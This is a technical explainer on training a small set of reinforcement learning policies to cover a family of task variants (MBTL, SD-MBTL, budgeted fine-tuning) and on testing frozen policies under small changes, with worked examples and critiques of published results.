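Published comparisons usually allow each independently trained policy to run only on its own variant, while policies in the small set can run on any variant. An engineer who had trained all 100 policies could also test every policy on every variant and use the best one for each. If the tests are accurate, this does at least as well as choosing from any 15 of those policies. A small set can therefore save a great deal of training, but it can't outperform the full set when both are used this way.

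### How model-based transfer learning chooses a variant

Cho and colleagues' model-based transfer learning (MBTL) is a method for choosing which task to train on next. It is "model-based" because it models how performance changes across the family of tasks. Unlike DreamerV3, it doesn't learn a model of the environment.

After each training run, the engineer tests the new policy on every variant and records U(x′), the best score so far on each variant x′. MBTL then predicts, for every untrained variant x, how well training on x would go and how well the resulting policy would do on the other variants.

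A Gaussian process makes the first prediction. It treats the training scores on different variants as normally distributed and correlated, with a correlation that shrinks as the variants get further apart:

ρ = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²).

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation ρ between two variants' scores fades with distance. Suppose the initial guess for every variant is a score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the first run, at x = 0, scores 0.8. Ignoring noise, the new estimate for another variant has mean 0.6 + 0.2ρ and standard deviation 0.2√(1 − ρ²). With ℓ = 1, a variant at distance 1 has ρ = 0.61, so its estimate is 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.16. At distance 3, ρ is 0.01 and the estimate barely changes.

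With several observed scores, the same calculation uses matrices:

μ(x) = m + cᵀ(C + τ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

s²(x) = v − cᵀ(C + τ²I)⁻¹c

Here m and v are the initial mean and variance, y lists the scores observed so far, c lists the covariances between x and the trained variants, C holds the covariances among the trained variants, and τ² is the noise variance.

For the second prediction, Cho and colleagues assume that a policy trained on variant x and applied to variant x′ loses performance in proportion to the distance between them. The loss is θ|x − x′|, where θ is a fixed slope.

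The acquisition function combines the two predictions into a single number for each candidate:

a(x) = average over x′ of max(0, μ(x) + √β s(x) − θ|x − x′| − U(x′)).

The first two terms give an optimistic estimate of the training score. Subtracting the transfer loss gives the predicted score on x′, and subtracting U(x′) gives the improvement over the best existing policy. The maximum with zero reflects that the engineer can keep using the old policy if the new one does worse on x′. MBTL trains next on the variant with the largest a(x).

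The optimism favours variants about which little is known. In the experiments β was 2 log(Nk²) at the k-th selection, so with 100 variants the fifth selection used an estimate about four standard deviations above the mean. Expected improvement, another standard acquisition function, gave similar results, so the exact rule seems to matter little. With only one or two scores the Gaussian process mostly reflects its initial guess, so Cho and colleagues first collect three more by training each time on the variant whose best score so far is lowest.

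### One selection worked through

In this example, there are five variants, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and θ = 0.1. The engineer has trained one policy, at 0, which scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on them. The optimistic estimates for training at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90.

A policy trained at 3 should then score 0.90 there, 0.80 on variants 2 and 4, 0.70 on variant 1 and 0.60 on variant 0. Compared with the existing policy, it gains 0.40 on variant 3, 0.40 on variant 4 and 0.20 on variant 2, and nothing on the other two. The average gain is 1.00/5 = 0.20. The other candidates work the same way:

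| Train next at | Gain on 0 | Gain on 1 | Gain on 2 | Gain on 3 | Gain on 4 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The engineer trains on variant 3. Variant 4 has the lowest current score and an equally high estimate, but it is at the end of the range, so a policy trained there can help fewer neighbouring variants.

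If training at 3 reaches 0.90 and the linear gap holds, the average of the best scores rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If training stalls at 0.60, the average rises only to 0.64. The low score also lowers the estimates around variant 3, so MBTL is more likely to train on a different variant next. Training at 4, for example, might still produce a good policy for variant 3.

MBTL considers only one selection at a time, so its average score can end up slightly below the best possible. Suppose every policy would score 0.9 on its own variant. Variant 2 is then the best single place to train, with an average of 0.78, and adding any second policy raises this to 0.82. Training at 1 and 3 would have given 0.84. Even spacing produces that pair, but the engineer has to know the number of policies beforehand, and a fixed plan doesn't adjust for a failed run.

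### What the regret bound guarantees

Cho and colleagues also adapt a standard theorem about Gaussian processes. Let A(x) be the average score, over all variants, of the policy trained at x. The regret of a selection is the highest possible A minus the A of the chosen variant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret after K selections is at most

√(K C₁ β_K γ_K),

where C₁ = 8/log(1 + τ⁻²), β_K is the optimism factor and γ_K is the most information that K noisy scores can give about the unknown function. Both β_K and γ_K grow slowly, so the average regret per selection tends towards zero as K grows. A second theorem gives a tighter bound if the set of variants worth considering shrinks quickly enough, but the rates at which it shrinks are assumptions.

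The bound is of little use for 15 selections. If the initial variance is 1, even a single score contributes ½ log(1 + τ⁻²) to γ_K, so C₁γ_K is at least 4 and the bound on the average regret is at least 2√(β_K/K). With 100 variants, K = 15 and δ = 0.05, this minimum is about 2.7, while scores only run from 0 to 1. The minimum stays above 1 even after training on all 100 variants.

Another problem is that regret is defined for each policy separately. An engineer could train several nearly identical policies in the middle of the range, each with almost no regret, and still leave both ends badly covered. The theorem doesn't measure how well the policies complement one another, which is what matters when there are only a handful.

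The assumptions are also a poor match for unreliable training. The method assumes that performance varies smoothly with the context and that training is deterministic, so training on a variant always gives the same score. If one seed reaches 0.9 and the next 0.2, the engineer's results will fit neither assumption. The Gaussian process in the experiments used a noise standard deviation of 0.001, which treats each training score as almost exact, so one unlucky seed can lower the predicted scores of similar variants.

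### Results on traffic and control tasks

Cho and colleagues tested MBTL on 22 families of tasks, each varying one number. Ten came from traffic simulations and involved controlling signals, driving to reduce emissions, or advising human drivers on speed or acceleration. These families had 40 or 50 variants each. The other twelve used a pendulum, the cart-pole, a two-legged walker and HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot). They had 100 variants each, with one physical setting ranging from a tenth to ten times its default.

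The researchers used standard algorithms (deep Q-learning, TRPO or PPO) and three seeds. The multi-policy methods trained on up to 15 variants, then used the best policy on each target. The oracle chose its variants with full knowledge of how every policy would transfer. Average scores, scaled between 0 and 1, were as follows:

| Method | Traffic | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 0.678 | 0.809 |
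| Multi-task training | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| 15 variants chosen at random | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| 15 variants chosen by MBTL | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| Oracle | 0.785 | 0.930 |

MBTL clearly beats both training a separate policy for each variant and training one policy for all of them. But choosing the training variants at random achieves about 90 per cent of MBTL's improvement over separate policies, on both traffic and control tasks. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having several policies to choose from, and only a little from carefully selecting which variants to train on.

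This small advantage is probably real, since MBTL's average was higher than random choice's in 16 of the 22 families, lower in five and equal in one. But three seeds are too few to tell whether MBTL is better in an individual family. In the task of advising drivers on speed at a highway ramp, for example, MBTL scored 0.743 and random choice 0.721, with standard deviations of 0.060 and 0.054.

The linear model of the gap explains even less of MBTL's success. Cho and colleagues compared the predicted gaps with the measured ones and found correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 for many tasks, so the predictions accounted for at most a quarter of the variation. For HalfCheetah the correlations were close to zero, yet MBTL averaged 0.93 against 0.66 for independent training. Choosing the training tasks at random averaged 0.92, so a good model of the gap was hardly needed.

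A handful doesn't always win. When the cart's mass varied, independent training scored 0.947 and MBTL 0.915.

There is also less room to improve on MBTL than the table suggests. Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026) point out in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* that this oracle picks different variants for each seed, as if it knew in advance which runs would go well, which no real selection method can know.

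### Where the factor of 43 comes from

Cho and colleagues report that MBTL matches the standard approaches with up to 43 times fewer samples. For each family, they counted how many policies MBTL had to train before its average score matched the better of independent and multi-task training. When HalfCheetah's friction varied, MBTL needed one, three and three policies across the three seeds, an average of 2.33. Dividing the 100 variants by 2.33 gives 43. In the family with varying gravity, MBTL needed two policies in every seed, which gives a ratio of 50, higher than the reported maximum. The median over the 22 families is about 21. The lowest ratio is about 3, from a highway-ramp family in which MBTL needed three and four policies in two seeds but 32 in the other.

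Cathy Wu, one of the researchers, says in a SciTechDaily article that when two policies are enough for 100 tasks, either the data from the other 98 tasks "was not necessary" or training on all 100 confuses the algorithm. The low scores of independent training suggest another explanation, that many of the 100 separate runs went badly, since policies trained on other variants did better on the same tasks. The ratio of 43 therefore partly reflects a weak baseline. A more reliable training method would raise the score that MBTL has to match, and the ratio would probably fall.

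The ratio also leaves out the samples used for testing, which can outnumber those used for training. In Zhou and colleagues' later cart-pole experiments, each policy trained for 5 million steps and then ran 100 test episodes on each of 900 variants. If every episode lasted the full 500 steps, testing a single policy took 45 million steps. In a simulator, test steps take less computation than training steps because they involve no learning, and fewer episodes would often be enough. But on a physical robot, each step takes the same time whether or not the policy is learning, so most of the saving could disappear.

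An engineer can't tell when MBTL has matched independent training without doing both. A practical rule is to set a required score for each variant and stop training new policies when the best policy for each variant reaches its score, or when new policies stop improving the scores.

### Picking the policy for each variant

The reported scores assume that the engineer knows which policy is best on each target. In simulation, the engineer can easily find out by testing every policy on every target, but should then measure the chosen policy's score again on fresh episodes. These tests collect data from the target, so a method that picks policies this way isn't strictly zero-shot, even though it never retrains them.

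Without tests on the target, an engineer can estimate each policy's score there by subtracting the expected transfer loss from its training score, then choose the policy with the highest estimate. This is better than choosing the policy trained nearest to the target, which works badly if that policy's training failed. In the worked example, suppose training at 3 stalled at 0.60. For variant 2, the estimates are 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 for the policy from 3 and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 for the policy from 0. The engineer would correctly choose the policy from 0, even though variant 2 is closer to 3.

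Both rules fail if the context is unknown when the policy is used, as when a robot steps onto a floor of unknown friction. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes having to infer a hidden context as a particular challenge for zero-shot generalisation. A handful of policies then needs an extra component to identify the variant from the first few steps, and a wrong guess may select a policy that fails immediately.

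### Contexts with several dimensions

The first version of MBTL handled only one varying number. With three numbers and ten values of each, a family has 1,000 variants, and a Gaussian process needs many more scores to make useful predictions. Zhou and colleagues address this with structure detection (SD-MBTL), which looks for a simple pattern in the transfer scores and uses it to choose where to train.

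They split the score of a policy trained on x and tested on y into four parts:

J(π_x, y) = C + f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y).

C is the overall average, f(x) reflects the quality of the policy, g(y) reflects how easy the target is, and h(x, y) reflects the mismatch between the two variants, which is zero when x = y. In some families f is nearly constant and h falls steadily with distance. The formula then becomes

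J(π_x, y) = J(π_y, y) − dist(x, y).

Zhou and colleagues call this pattern "Mountain" because performance falls in every direction away from the variant the policy trained on. If the pattern holds, the engineer can ignore the training scores and choose the training variants that minimise the average distance from each variant to the nearest trained one, which is a clustering problem.

After each run, the program checks for the pattern by testing two conditions. The trained policies must differ less from one another in quality than each policy's score varies across targets, and performance must fall in both directions from the training context in more than half of the dimensions. If both conditions hold, the program uses clustering. Otherwise, it uses an improved form of MBTL that learns the slopes from measured transfer scores instead of fixing one slope in advance.

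The Mountain formula implies that no transferred policy beats the one trained on the target, so it does not account for failed training. But in a family of two-legged walkers that the paper classifies as a Mountain, 12 policies trained on randomly chosen variants averaged 0.805, higher than the 0.779 averaged by the policies trained on each of the 512 variants. The formula is an approximation that helps to spread out the training runs, but it does not predict which of them will fail.

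The experiments used PPO with three runs per variant on four families, each with three varying numbers:

| Family | Policies in the handful | Independent | Multi-task | Random choice | Improved MBTL | Clustering | Switching | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 12 | 0.935 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Two-legged walker | 12 | 0.779 | 0.568 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.832 | 0.826 | 0.863 |
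| Low-emission driving | 50 | 0.205 | 0.379 | 0.529 | 0.584 | 0.488 | 0.568 | 0.631 |
| Crop management | 50 | 0.213 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.221 |

This oracle chooses one sequence of variants for all the runs, so it is a fairer target than the earlier one. Switching between the two methods usually performs almost as well as the better one, which is useful when the engineer doesn't know which pattern a family follows. Clustering alone does worse than random choice on the driving tasks, and the improved MBTL is barely better than random choice on the walker.

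The paper's headline improvement of 12.49 per cent needs more caution. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the oracle, switching averages 0.293 over the four families and the improved MBTL averages 0.168. Nearly all of this difference comes from crop management, where the two methods' raw scores are 0.2201 and 0.2193. Random choice and the oracle differ by only 0.0016 in that family, so the 0.0008 between the two methods is half the scale. Without crop management, both methods average about a third on the scale.

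The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty. Three runs per variant took several months, so Zhou and colleagues recombined them into 100 artificial data sets. These show how much the results depend on which run is used for each variant, but they can't reveal a kind of failure that didn't occur in any of the three runs.

In these later experiments, multi-task training ranked first on the cart-pole, though it ranked last in all three cart-pole families of Cho and colleagues. The settings went up to only twice their defaults instead of ten times. The single policy also trained for 500 million steps, about eight times as many as the 12 separate policies combined. Either fact might explain the change in ranking. For a narrow family of easy tasks, one policy that receives the context may well be enough.

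### Dividing a training budget among specialised copies

MBTL and SD-MBTL train every policy in full from random weights. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), from Nanyang Technological University, MIT and the University of Illinois, instead trains one policy on the whole family first, then makes several copies and trains each further on one region. The method also determines how much of the remaining training budget each copy gets.

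It counts a variant as covered if at least one copy reaches a set score there, and it tries to cover as many variants as possible. Each copy first receives a small, equal amount of training, with tests on every variant after each unit of budget. For every pair of copy and variant, a program then fits the curve

F(y) = L ± Be^(−dy),

where y is the budget spent, L is the level at which the score settles, B is the size of the change and d is its speed. The sign allows for scores that get worse, as they may when a copy specialises elsewhere.

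The fitted curves predict which variants each copy would cover at each possible budget. An integer linear program, which optimises whole-number choices exactly, finds the budget split with the largest total coverage. The engineer spends part of the budget according to this split, retests the copies, refits the curves and solves the program again.

An invented example shows why it helps to plan the whole split of training in advance. Copy A covers variants 1 to 3 after one unit of training and 1 to 5 after two or more. Copy B covers variants 3 and 4 after one unit and 4 to 8 after two. With three units available, always choosing the largest immediate gain gives the first two to A. The third then adds nothing, whichever copy gets it, so only five variants are covered. Giving one unit to A and two to B would cover all eight.

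The main experiments included two delivery-routing problems, the cart-pole and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Each family had 1,000 variants. With three copies and 100 units of budget, the percentages of variants covered were:

| Family | Starting policy | One policy trained further | Equal split | Planned split | Best possible split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing with limited vehicle capacity | 6.8 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 18.7 | 26.7 |
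| Routing with delivery times | 40.9 | 44.8 | 42.8 | 45.8 | 49.4 |
| Cart-pole | 66.6 | 74.5 | 65.4 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Ant | 31.1 | 31.1 | 53.0 | 97.7 | 100.0 |

The planned split covered far more variants than the equal split on three of the four families. On the cart-pole, the equal split did worse than training one policy further, so having several policies was not enough by itself.

The Ant figures exaggerate the difference because they depend on a sharp threshold. A variant counted as covered if the policy's return on it reached 6.9. The starting policies from the three seeds had mean returns of 6.917, 6.825 and 6.858. They covered 93.4, 0 and 0 per cent of the variants, an average of 31.1 per cent, although their mean returns differed by only about 1 per cent. An engineer using this measure should also look at the returns.

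Both routing results come from a single seed, as does the main result on Meta-World, a set of 50 robot-arm tasks. In that result, the planned split covered 74 per cent of the tasks and further training of one policy covered 60 per cent. In a smaller Meta-World experiment with five seeds, the averages were 61.6 and 60.8 per cent respectively, a difference of less than half a task.

The method takes the regions as given, but the choice of regions matters a lot. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* reports results for eight sets of three regions on the first routing problem. Coverage with a planned split ranged from 11.4 to 21.8 per cent across these sets, a spread about as large as the gain from planning the split. A method like SD-MBTL could choose the regions, but the experiments don't combine the two methods.

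The approach also depends on a reasonably good starting policy. If training on the whole family fails, every copy starts from a failed policy, whereas separate runs could each still succeed. An engineer whose training often fails should probably begin with separate runs on a few variants. Specialised copies make more sense once one policy works moderately well across the family, though the paper doesn't compare them directly with MBTL.

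## Testing a trained policy under small changes

A few policies can cover a family of variants only if each policy also works on variants somewhat different from the one it trained on. A cross-evaluation table shows how different they can be, but only for the variants used in training. Machines in use are also subject to motor wear, sensor noise and delayed commands, so a policy needs testing under these conditions too.

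### Changing one factor at a time

The engineer first freezes the policy, including the running statistics that normalise its observations. If the policy has a memory, it may use it within an episode, but the engineer clears it before each new one. The first test leaves the environment unchanged, to confirm that training worked.

Next, the engineer changes one factor in small steps, in both directions. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, provides a useful template. On three simulated walking and running robots, it multiplies gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 and 1.1, then by 0.8 and 1.2, and so on out to 0.6 and 1.4. It trains five policies per method, each with a different seed, and runs each policy for 20 episodes per setting with the same evaluation seed.

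This invented table shows why the results for each seed matter. Five policies trained on the one-metre cart-pole, where the highest score is 500 and 475 counts as a pass:

| Pole length (metres) | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 500 | 500 | 495 | 500 | 500 | 499 |
| 1.2 | 500 | 490 | 480 | 500 | 130 | 420 |
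| 1.3 | 495 | 470 | 150 | 480 | 60 | 331 |
| 1.4 | 480 | 120 | 70 | 450 | 40 | 232 |

The average score falls gradually, but three of the five policies collapse between one length and the next. At 1.2 metres the average is below the threshold, although four of the policies still pass. All five scored 500 on the pole they trained on, so the engineer could not have spotted the problem with seed 5 from the training scores.

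A policy's point of failure is the first setting, moving outwards from the training value, at which it drops below the threshold. This is 1.2 metres for seed 5, 1.3 for seeds 2 and 3, 1.4 for seed 4 and beyond 1.4 for seed 1. An engineer who needs only one policy can pick seed 1 and test it again on fresh episodes, but someone judging the training method should report all five curves.

A lower score may also mean that the changed task is harder. If a classical controller or a policy trained on the 1.3-metre pole scores 500 with that pole, seed 3's score of 150 is due to fragility.

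### Combining factors

Two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. A policy might cope with weaker motors by pushing for longer, and with a slight delay by pushing hard enough to catch up. With both weaker motors and a delay, it may not have enough time or strength to recover.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Testing four factors one at a time, with eight changed settings each, takes 32 tests, but testing every combination takes 6,561 (9⁴, counting the unchanged setting). The engineer can instead draw combinations at random from the range expected in use. By the same arithmetic as for counting successful training runs, if 59 random combinations all pass, the policy passes on more than 95 per cent of that range, with 95 per cent confidence. Random draws can easily miss a rare, very harmful combination, and finding one takes a search for the worst case.

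Chen and colleagues changed several factors at once on Hopper, the one-legged robot, using ranges from earlier work on a humanoid. They varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the torso, added noise to the motor commands and delayed them by one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds). They tested the strongest method that learns by interacting and the strongest that learns from recorded data, both designed for robustness. Both scored less than half their normal score. The delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds. Delay might matter less for a robot arm, which might only reach its target late, than for a balancing robot, which falls when a correction comes late.

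### Where a change can enter

It helps to sort changes by the part of the system they affect, because each part needs its own scale and its own repair.

| Part | Example on the cart-pole | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | the pole is longer or the cart heavier | ratio to the training value |
| Rules | the attempt ends 1.5 units from the centre, not 2.4 | limits, goals, available moves |
| Appearance | the camera picture has a new background | colour, brightness, blur |
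| Sensors | the angle reads one degree too high | offset, noise, delay |
| Actuators | pushes arrive 0.02 seconds late or at 80 per cent force | strength, noise, delay |

For an agent that calls software tools, a renamed command would be a change of rules.

A frozen policy no longer learns from rewards, so changing them cannot affect it. Chen and colleagues therefore apply noisy and delayed rewards during training, then test the trained policy in the normal environment. This tests training robustness, even though it appears in the same benchmark.

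The size of a change in the input is a poor guide to its effect on performance. Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They had fine-tuned it on human demonstrations of putting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33 per cent under the strongest blur. That blur altered the image by 13 per cent, whereas a change in brightness altered it about seven times as much but hardly reduced performance.

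It is more useful to judge a policy by the variation the robot will meet. In logs from the real robot, the delay was 83 milliseconds and the noise in its commands was 0.020 radians, both at the second of the benchmark's four levels. An engineer can therefore put off fixing a failure at the fourth level, but not one at the second.

The choice of score also affects what a test reveals. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano. When they added noise to the readings of two controllers sharing four hands, the reward hardly changed. But the F1 score, which combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of correct keys that were pressed, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. In a drawer-opening task from Chen and colleagues, two methods each succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes under changed conditions, but one kept the strain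 on the arm's joints within its limit in 84 per cent of episodes and the other in none.

### Early tests of frozen policies

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on between 1 and 100 different starting states, then tested them on 100 new ones. In some tests they also added random noise to every reading. These are the scores of policies trained on 100 starting states, where higher is better even for the negative numbers:

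| Task | No noise | Increasing noise | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 122.4 | 119.9 | 99.7 | 66.8 | 35.8 |
| Acrobot, from joint readings | −107.5 | −111.9 | −155.1 | −182.8 | −196.8 |
| Acrobot, from images | −83.6 | −84.7 | −200.3 | −199.9 | −200.7 |
| Reacher | −11.4 | −11.4 | −11.7 | −12.7 | −14.3 |

Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that must swing its tip up, and Reacher is a two-link arm that must touch a target. The noise levels differ between tasks, so the table is best read one row at a time.

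The cart-pole policy lost almost half its score when the noise had a variance of 0.001. This is a typical error of 0.03, or about 1.8 degrees in the angle reading, and an attempt ends when the pole tilts 12 degrees. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because noisy readings carry less information. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with noise for comparison, so we don't know how much of the loss was due to fragility.

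In the two Acrobot rows, the score falls steadily with joint readings but abruptly with images. For images, a noise variance of 0.001 has almost no effect, but 0.002 ruins the policy. Policies trained on 1, 2, 5 or 10 starting states all show this sudden drop, so testing them only at 0.001 would have made them look robust.

Training on more varied starting states helped, but less so as the noise grew. In Thrower, where an arm throws a ball at a goal, the policies trained on 100 starts scored 49 points more without noise than those trained on one. At the highest noise level, the advantage was 21 points.

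*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguished interpolation, where the test settings lie within the range used in training, from extrapolation, where they lie outside it. Extrapolation was harder. Surprisingly, the standard algorithms PPO and A2C interpolated fairly well and did better overall than versions designed to generalise.

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, added difficulties such as delays and noise to four simulated tasks, including a cart-pole and a walking humanoid. They report that two leading algorithms failed quickly when several mild difficulties occurred together. By default, they scored each agent on its last 100 episodes of training, with the difficulties already present, because a real machine has no separate test phase. Low scores measured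 this way are evidence about training robustness, but they don't show how a policy trained without the difficulties would cope with them.

### Atari agents on easier games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2025) tests agents on easier versions of their games. Most robustness tests make the task harder, so a low score could be due to the added difficulty.

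HackAtari is a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, made by overwriting values in a game's memory while it runs. One variation stops all the cars in *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. Others remove the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player in *Kangaroo*, or line up the floating ice blocks in *Frostbite* and hold them still. Some changes are smaller, affecting only colours or moving the shields in *Space Invaders* by one to three pixels.

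One study tested trained agents, with no further learning, on about 30 variations of 17 games, using 30 episodes per game and agent. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is expert human play. DQN, the original deep Q-learning agent for Atari, lost about 1.3 points, and PPO lost about 1.2. IMPALA, which has a more elaborate network, lost only 0.5 and stayed above the expert level on average. SCoBots, which makes decisions from a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, lost 0.2, but it started from a lower score.

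To check that the variations were easier, Delfosse and colleagues recruited about 130 people, at least eight for each of 15 games. Each person practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played a variation for 15. Average scores rose on the variation in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changed the maze. IMPALA's score fell by more than half on 10 of the same 15 variations, and the other deep agents did worse.

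The comparison supports the claim that most of the variations were no harder, but it overstates the difference between people and agents. People kept learning throughout and always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, while the agents' weights were frozen. A fairer comparison would give agents some experience of the variation or have half the people play it first.

Delfosse and colleagues also selected the 15 variations rather than sampling them at random, choosing ones on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do well. The 10 failures out of 15 therefore show that such cases are easy to find, not that two-thirds of small changes break IMPALA. Even so, an agent that has mastered crossing a road should not need the cars to move, so a failure when they are stopped is hard to dismiss.

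### The benchmarks of 2026

RobustRLlib is much broader than the earlier tests. Its main comparison includes 20 algorithms and 220 changed settings across locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving. Scores fell with each increase in the level of change, for both standard algorithms and those designed to be robust. The robust group was ahead by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the strongest, on a scale where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is an expert or a similar reference.

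These averages mix very different changes. The mildest level raises or lowers gravity by 10 per cent for a walking robot, but cuts motor strength by 60 per cent for one of the reaching tasks. The combined test for a pushing arm is more extreme, multiplying the joints' damping by anything from 0.02 to 1,800. A policy that fails there may still tolerate any change its owner is likely to see. The curve for each task and factor is therefore more useful to an engineer than the overall ranking.

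*OmniPiano* found that errors in the motor commands and in the hands' starting position hurt PPO most, while changes in friction and gravity did less harm. The starting position moved by up to 5 centimetres, about the width of two white keys, and gravity changed by up to about 15 per cent. These agents appear to have trained with the disturbances present, so the result suggests which changes are hard to learn under, and the order of harm may be different for a frozen policy.

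*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language-action models on 80 household tasks with a two-armed robot. These models learnt from demonstrations, not rewards, but like a trained reinforcement learning policy, each is a frozen neural network that chooses actions from observations. Placing 6 to 15 extra objects in the robot's way lowered the success rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Most of the drop came with the first six objects. The paper didn't test one to five, so it isn't clear where the drop begins.

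Training had included cluttered scenes. Li and colleagues also trained versions of π0.5 on a single kind of scene and tested them on 12 of the tasks, which gives a small cross-evaluation table of success rates:

| Trained on | Tested on clean scenes | Tested on cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scenes only | 0.712 | 0.238 |
| Cluttered scenes only | 0.667 | 0.554 |

The policy trained on clean scenes scored 0.474 lower when objects were added. The policy trained on cluttered scenes reached 0.554 with the same objects present, so at least 0.316 of that loss was due to fragility. The remaining 0.158 may be due to cluttered scenes being harder or to imperfect training. The policy trained on clutter was much less fragile, scoring almost as well on clean scenes as the policy trained on them.

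### Changes that policies tolerate

Many small changes do little harm. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the range of Thrower's starting states by 20, the score of policies trained on 100 starting states fell only from −49.7 to −50.3. In Reacher, policies trained on 100 starting states scored −14.3 under the largest noise, well above the −27.2 scored without noise by policies trained on two. About ten starting states were enough to train an Acrobot policy that did well on new ones.

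In *RoboPRO*, mild blur, lighting changes and shifts of up to five pixels didn't lower the average success rate of any of the three models. The rate for π0.5 rose from 0.65 to 0.69, but this may be chance, because the 0.65 comes from 480 episodes and is uncertain by about 4 points. New textures and unfamiliar objects made almost no difference. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 6 to 8 points.

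π0.5 therefore tolerated blur in one benchmark and lost two-thirds of its performance to blur in the other. The tasks differed and so did the strength of the blur. A statement that a model "is robust to blur" means little without the amount of blur and the task.

The structure of the policy can also protect it from some changes. New colours had little effect on the object-based agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested, because they barely changed the list of objects the agents received. Changes to how the game worked still caused large drops in performance.

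### Memorised action sequences

Policies can fail under small changes for several reasons, and knowing the reason helps in choosing a repair. The simplest is that the policy has learnt a sequence of actions instead of a response to what it observes. If an environment always starts in the same state and contains no randomness, the same actions always produce the same result. A policy can then earn a high return while using its observations only to keep its place in the sequence. *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework for Atari agents, notes that the original Atari test environment rewarded such memorisation.

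*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced a remedy called sticky actions. At every step, with a fixed probability, the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With a probability of 0.25, a sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, would run as planned only 0.3 per cent of the time (0.75²⁰). A policy that responds to the screen can correct a repeated move at the next step, but a memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game. In the experiments with *Dopamine*, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of the two agents tested, although one improved at *Space Invaders*.

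Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents with sticky actions at 0.25, so fixed sequences are unlikely to explain the failures on easier games.

Agents can also memorise many situations separately. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents trained on 20,000 random mazes still did noticeably worse on new mazes. Zhang and colleagues tested memorisation directly by multiplying the rewards in parts of the environment by random numbers between −1 and 1. With a single starting state, policies learnt these meaningless rewards. With 100 starting states and a different random pattern for each, they mostly learnt the real reward underneath, as long as some of it was left.

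### Reliance on incidental features

A policy may respond to its observations but use the wrong part of them. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that agents used this clue. In one HackAtari variation, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The game is no harder, since the ball is still in full view, but the agents miss the ball without the clue.

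Training does not discourage a policy from watching the paddle instead of the ball, because the policy earns the same reward either way as long as the two move together. Common tools for inspecting networks may not reveal the problem. For example, maps of which parts of the screen influence a *Pong* agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible.

Testers can check whether a policy relies on a feature that shouldn't matter by changing only that feature. If the policy fails when its opponent is hidden, it was relying on seeing the opponent. This reliance also explains why some tiny changes do so much damage. The harm depends on whether the change disrupts a feature the policy uses, and hardly at all on the size of the change.

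### Errors that feed on themselves

In the third mechanism, small errors accumulate, even without memorisation or a false clue. A small change in the physics puts the agent in a slightly different state from the one it would have reached in training. From there it may choose a slightly worse action, which takes it further from its training states.

A simple model shows when this matters. Let e be the distance between the agent's state and the states it knows from training. At each step the policy multiplies this distance by k, and the changed physics adds a further d:

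next e = k·e + d.

If k is below 1, the policy corrects errors faster than they build up, and e settles at d/(1−k). With k = 0.9, e settles at 0.5 when d = 0.05 and at 1.0 when d doubles to 0.10.

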